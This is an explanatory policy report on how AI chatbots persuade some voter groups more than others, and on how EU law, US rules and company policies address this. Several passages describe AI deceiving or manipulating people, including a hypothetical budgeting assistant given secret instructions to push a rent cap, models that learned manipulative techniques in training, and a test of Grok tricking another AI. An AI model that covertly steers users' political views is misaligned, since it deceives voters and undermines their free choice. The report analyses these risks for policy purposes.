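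If chatbots inform voters, the least informed people should change most, and this uneven effect would make political influence more equal. Suppose 80% of homeowners and 40% of renters know where the parties stand on a rent cap, and a chatbot teaches a quarter of the rest in each group. The share who know rises to 85% of homeowners and 55% of renters, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30. Some renters may change their vote once they know which party agrees with them.

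AI might also help people take part in discussion. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which Afghan citizens discussed contentious political issues in mixed groups. Adding an AI to the discussion widened the range of ideas that women contributed. In an American experiment, an AI suggested less hostile wording to people who disagreed about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions, and the conversations improved when they did. People may still be reluctant to join such discussions. In another study that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite, people were less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI than in an identical one run by humans, and expected its quality to be lower.

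Whether people end up better informed depends on the accuracy of the AI and on what they would otherwise have heard. In the British contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less so. Many campaign messages are selective or misleading, so even an imperfect chatbot could leave someone better informed if they would otherwise have heard only those messages.

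The people with the most to learn from chatbots may be the least likely to ask them questions. Christiano points out that people often don't know what information they lack, and most Americans aged 65 or over never use a chatbot. He puts more hope in better schools, trade unions and giving workers a say in how their firms are run, which would give people a reason to follow politics and practice in judging it. He cites studies showing that union members know more about economic and workplace issues than others in the same jobs.

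## Laws and company rules that could respond

Neither EU law nor US federal law limits how much more an AI may persuade one group than another. Existing laws mainly restrict deception, the exploitation of a few vulnerable groups and the use of sensitive data in political advertising. Some protect data about people's political views, but none treats those views as a vulnerability. Of the possible reforms, warning users about a chatbot's motives and making its claims more accurate have the best support, though neither reliably narrows the gap between groups.

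### Two EU bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

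The exploitation ban mostly doesn't name the groups that stand out in the chatbot trials. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude other kinds of vulnerability, so supporting a particular party, trusting AI or knowing little about an issue doesn't qualify someone for protection. Loneliness doesn't qualify either, because anyone can be lonely. Age does, but the guidelines focus mainly on scams and harmful sales tactics aimed at older people. In the Polish election trial, political arguments moved older people less than younger ones.

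A campaign that exploits some other weakness could still breach the ban on manipulation. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it can cover an AI that learned manipulative techniques during training. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group or, if messages are highly personalised, on particular individuals. This partly addresses the worry that a group average can hide serious harm to a few people.

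Significant harm is hard to establish in politics. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and wider harm to society may compound these. One example is a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants towards violent extremism, but no example has a changed vote as its only harm. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections.

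The hypothetical budgeting assistant's secret instructions to promote a rent cap would probably count as a manipulative technique, because the guidelines treat hidden influence as typical of manipulation. But the guidelines also require a substantial distortion of behaviour, and in the real eight-week experiment covert arguments moved opinion by only about one percentage point. An authority might fail to prove either the distortion or the harm.

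The campaign that openly uses invented statistics would be in a weaker position. The guidelines may excuse an AI that makes occasional factual errors if its maker has warned users and added safeguards, but not if the AI is intended for or used in sensitive settings, including elections.

### Campaign chatbots and disclosure

The AI Act also classifies AI intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which means companies may sell it only after assessing and reducing its risks. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives three examples: chatbots that try to win support for a candidate or policy, systems that target political advertisements, and tools that match voters to parties. A neutral chatbot that tells people where to vote is not high-risk, and neither is a system that only drafts slogans for a party to review.

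The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, too late for the French presidential election in spring 2027. A system on the market by the new date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are harder to classify because the category depends on a system's intended use. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* examines the Commission's draft guidelines, which exclude a general chatbot if it declines to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about elections. A chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool. The organisation wants the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, to state this more clearly and explain which safeguards are enough.

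Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that those systems generate. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) says these duties will reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. In trials, "AI-generated" labels have made little difference to persuasion, though the duties may reduce deception. Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them reduces persuasion more, but the AI Act's disclosure duty doesn't require that.

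ChatGPT will soon face further duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August, after it passed 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months from then to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Those risks include harm to elections and public debate, so regulators could ask whether ChatGPT's answers favour one side. It is too early to know if they will. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

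### Limits on political targeting

The European Union's political advertising regulation took full effect in October 2025. It lets advertisers use personal data to target online political advertisements only if they collected the data from the person concerned, obtained that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising, and did not use sensitive data to build a profile. According to the European Parliament's *Greater transparency in paid political advertising*, sensitive data includes ethnic origin and political opinion. The regulation also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age.

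The two EU laws therefore protect different groups. A campaign can't target online advertisements using profiles of people's political opinions, but it could still target adults by age with their consent. The AI Act's ban on exploitation protects people on the basis of age but not political opinion.

| Rule | Groups or traits it names | How it treats political outlook |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on exploitation | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Not a listed vulnerability |
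| AI Act, ban on manipulation | None | Relevant only if a technique exploits a weakness linked to it |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sensitive data such as ethnic origin and political opinion; people below voting age | Protected data |
| US order on federal purchases of AI | None | A possible bias in the AI's answers |
| Most US state laws on AI in campaigns | None | Not mentioned |

Parties are exempt when they message their members, former members and newsletter subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select further among them.

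The regulation would also help rival campaigns find out what voters have been told. Every advertisement must name its sponsor, and advertisers who target people must disclose which groups they chose, why, and how they used AI. Journalists, researchers and political opponents can request this information for free. A public archive will keep online advertisements for seven years. But an archive works better for finished advertisements than for chatbots that write something new for each voter, and storing every conversation would create privacy problems.

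### American rules

US law strongly protects political speech, and federal rules barely address persuasion. The best-known rule is President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful when people ask for facts, and must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

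In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. It also told them to obtain documents about each model from its supplier and to give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

The order covers the content of answers but not their effects on different audiences. It doesn't govern public chatbots, though it may affect them indirectly if companies find it cheaper to build one model for both markets. Critics doubt that the order is neutral because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favour.

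By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on AI in election campaigns. Most ban or require labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and would not normally cover a chatbot's written argument. A California law in force since 2019 comes closer to covering one. It forbids using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about whether it is a bot, so a campaign can comply by disclosing that it is.

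Stricter state laws may not survive in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive AI content about elections because it violated freedom of speech. A law against persuading one group more than another would probably be even harder to defend, because it would also restrict truthful arguments.

### What the companies allow and test

AI companies can impose limits that a legislature could not, and they can also drop them overnight, so the date of each version matters.

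| Company | Rule on campaigning | Persuasion in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No political campaigning or lobbying (October 2025) | Tracked as a major risk from 2023, dropped in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Campaign content allowed, but no deception or voter targeting (September 2025) | No threshold for persuasion in its 2025 safety policy |
| Google | No misleading claims about democratic processes (December 2024) | Threshold for harmful manipulation (September 2025) |
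| xAI | General duties to obey the law and avoid harm (January 2025) | Persuasion test reported for Grok 4 (August 2025) |

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to addressing group differences. OpenAI's 2025 specification for model behavior allowed general political persuasion, but not content that exploits the particular characteristics of an individual or demographic group for political ends. Anthropic relaxed an earlier ban on all campaign content but still forbade targeting voters. Either rule could cover the hypothetical campaign that contacts only people who are easily persuaded. But the company would have to notice the targeting, and a campaign can choose its audience with other software before it uses the chatbot.

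OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. It later stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and model specification.

Google moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold to its framework for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A small difference in persuasive effect between groups would fall far below that threshold, even if it were large enough to decide a close election.

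xAI's test measured whether Grok could trick another AI into saying a secret word. A test with no human participants can't show whether a model persuades older people or Republicans more than others. None of the four companies' frameworks required it to report persuasion by age, party or trust in AI.

The companies have put more work into political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test in which models received matching requests from opposite political viewpoints. It scored its own Claude models at 94% and 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

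These tests can show differences in what a chatbot tells people, but two equally good essays could still persuade their readers to different degrees. Anthropic's test also used single requests with no user history, so it would not detect a slant that comes from a chatbot's memory of the user.

### Comparing the options

A policy can reduce AI's persuasive effect on everyone and still leave some groups more affected than others. Another could even out the effects but also reduce the useful information people get. The table includes a judgement on each option, but the evidence for several of them is thin.

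| Option | Average persuasion | Gap between groups | Useful persuasion lost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Little change | No clear change | Little | Campaigns that prefer to seem human |
| Warning about motives | Falls by about half | Usually shrinks in points, but can grow | Possibly a lot | Health bodies and others that use AI to correct errors |
| Limits on targeting | Falls slightly | Evens out contact, but not persuadability | Messages for neglected voters | Campaigns and advertising platforms |
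| Neutrality | Falls a lot if the AI gives both sides | Shrinks if both cases are equally strong | Corrections of one-sided errors | AI companies, and whichever side has better evidence |
| Accuracy | Falls mainly for false claims | Can shrink or grow | Little | People who distrust the fact-checkers |
| Audits of real accounts | No direct effect | Reveals differences in content | None | AI companies and privacy advocates |
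| Reporting by group | No direct effect | Reveals differences in effect | None | AI companies and privacy advocates |

### How a uniform warning could widen a gap

Like a claim of bias, a warning shown to everyone can create a gap between groups if more people in one group read it. Suppose a chatbot would move groups A and B by 10 points each, and a warning halves its effect on anyone who reads it. If 90% of A and 50% of B read it, the average effect falls to 5.5 points in A but only to 7.5 in B. This could happen if the warning appears only in English, for example, or in small print that people with poor eyesight skip.

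A warning that everyone reads also widens the gap between two groups if it reduces the effect by more points in the group that was moving less. Suppose again that people with high trust in AI would move 12 points and people with low trust would move 4. If the warning reduces the first effect by 2 points and the second by 3, the gap grows from 8 points to 9.

Researchers don't yet know how often this happens. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports trials in which the warning's effect did not vary detectably between topics, but it gives no comparison between groups of people.

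Warnings may also weaken good arguments. The paper tested political attitudes on which both sides usually have reasonable arguments, and its authors caution that the results may differ for factual beliefs. Claims that ChatGPT is biased, at least, weakened its corrections of mistaken economic beliefs. A regulator could limit this effect by requiring a warning only when someone has instructed the chatbot to persuade. Chatbots that only answer questions would then carry no warning, and voters who saw one would know that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade.

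### Limits on targeting

A ban on tailored arguments would achieve little, since tailoring barely increased persuasion in the British experiments. Stopping campaigns from choosing their audience could matter more. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, a campaign shifted opinion by a third more for the same money when it could contact only the more persuadable group. A limit on targeting would remove that advantage, but each conversation would still shift the more persuadable group twice as much as the other.

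The limits also reduce useful political advertising. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025 rather than comply with the new regulation. That removed some manipulative targeting, but also honest advertisements from small parties that can't afford television. A campaign that wants to tell renters about a policy on renting now has fewer ways to reach them, even though they would benefit from the information.

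The strictness of the limit also matters. Since 2020 Google has restricted the targeting of election advertisements in many countries to age, gender, postcode and the subject of the page. This prevents campaigns from using detailed political profiles to target these advertisements, but they can still use one of the few traits that have predicted persuasion in a chatbot trial.

### Neutrality and accuracy

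A chatbot that always presents both sides would persuade people less on balance. If the case for a rent cap moves younger residents 10 points and older residents 6, and an equally strong case against it moves each group the same distance back, both groups end up roughly where they started, so the 4-point difference in effect disappears too.

But the two sides often don't have equally strong evidence. A chatbot that gave a conspiracy theory and its refutation equal weight would be neutral in a sense, but less useful to anyone who believed the theory. The American procurement order calls for both truthfulness and neutrality, so agencies will have to decide what to do when an accurate answer favours one party. A neutrality rule for all chatbots would also prevent people from asking for the best case for a single position, which is a normal way to prepare for a debate.

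Accuracy rules look more attractive because false claims seem to add little persuasive power in ordinary politics. Conspiracy theories may be an exception, since an AI that had to stick to the truth was worse at promoting them, but that is a welcome effect.

Greater accuracy can nevertheless widen the gap between groups. In the earlier example of sound and misleading arguments, raising the share of sound ones from 50% to 80% moves both groups closer to the truth, but the gap grows from 4 points to 5.2. A regulator who judged the accuracy rule only by the gap would wrongly reject it.

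The main objection to accuracy rules is that someone has to decide what is accurate. In the American election trial, the pro-Trump AI scored much lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris one, so many Republicans would probably see a strict accuracy rule as aimed at them. Rules about clear factual errors, such as wrong polling dates or invented quotations, would be easier to defend than rules about one-sidedness.

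### Audits of real accounts

Most audits of chatbots send questions directly to a model, without using a real person's account. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that this omits the company's instructions to the chatbot, its search tools and its memory of the user. Even with memory off, a chatbot may receive a user's full name and approximate location. In the project's audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts, memory changed the slant of answers most for questions about the news, so an audit limited to questions about how to register to vote would have missed much of this effect.

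Using real accounts also exposes private information. The researchers let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, then ran software to remove sensitive details. These steps protect people but limit the audit to those willing to take part. The EU's Digital Services Act could help because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest services, which now include ChatGPT. Companies will probably object that such access threatens trade secrets and their users' privacy.

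An audit checks whether two groups receive different answers, so it would not detect a chatbot that gives everyone the same misleading answer, even if one group is much more likely to believe it.

### Reporting persuasion by group

To find differences in effect between groups, companies would have to test their models on people and publish the results by group. Recruiting the 4,900 people needed to detect the age gap in the rent-cap example would cost about $12,000, at the $2.39 per contact that Chen and colleagues reported for a paid survey site. If older people made up only a tenth of the sample, the test would need about 13,600 people and cost about $32,500. Companies would also need to name the groups in advance to limit false alarms.

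Privacy law does not necessarily prevent such tests. Participants can consent to questions about their politics, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows more companies to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It is unclear whether uneven persuasion counts as bias under that rule.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to test their AI's effects by group. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company counts as exploiting poor people if it knows that its AI unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, but doesn't correct the problem. A company that never runs such tests is less likely to know. A legal duty to run them and publish the results would remove that incentive, but campaigns could also use the results to learn which groups to contact first.
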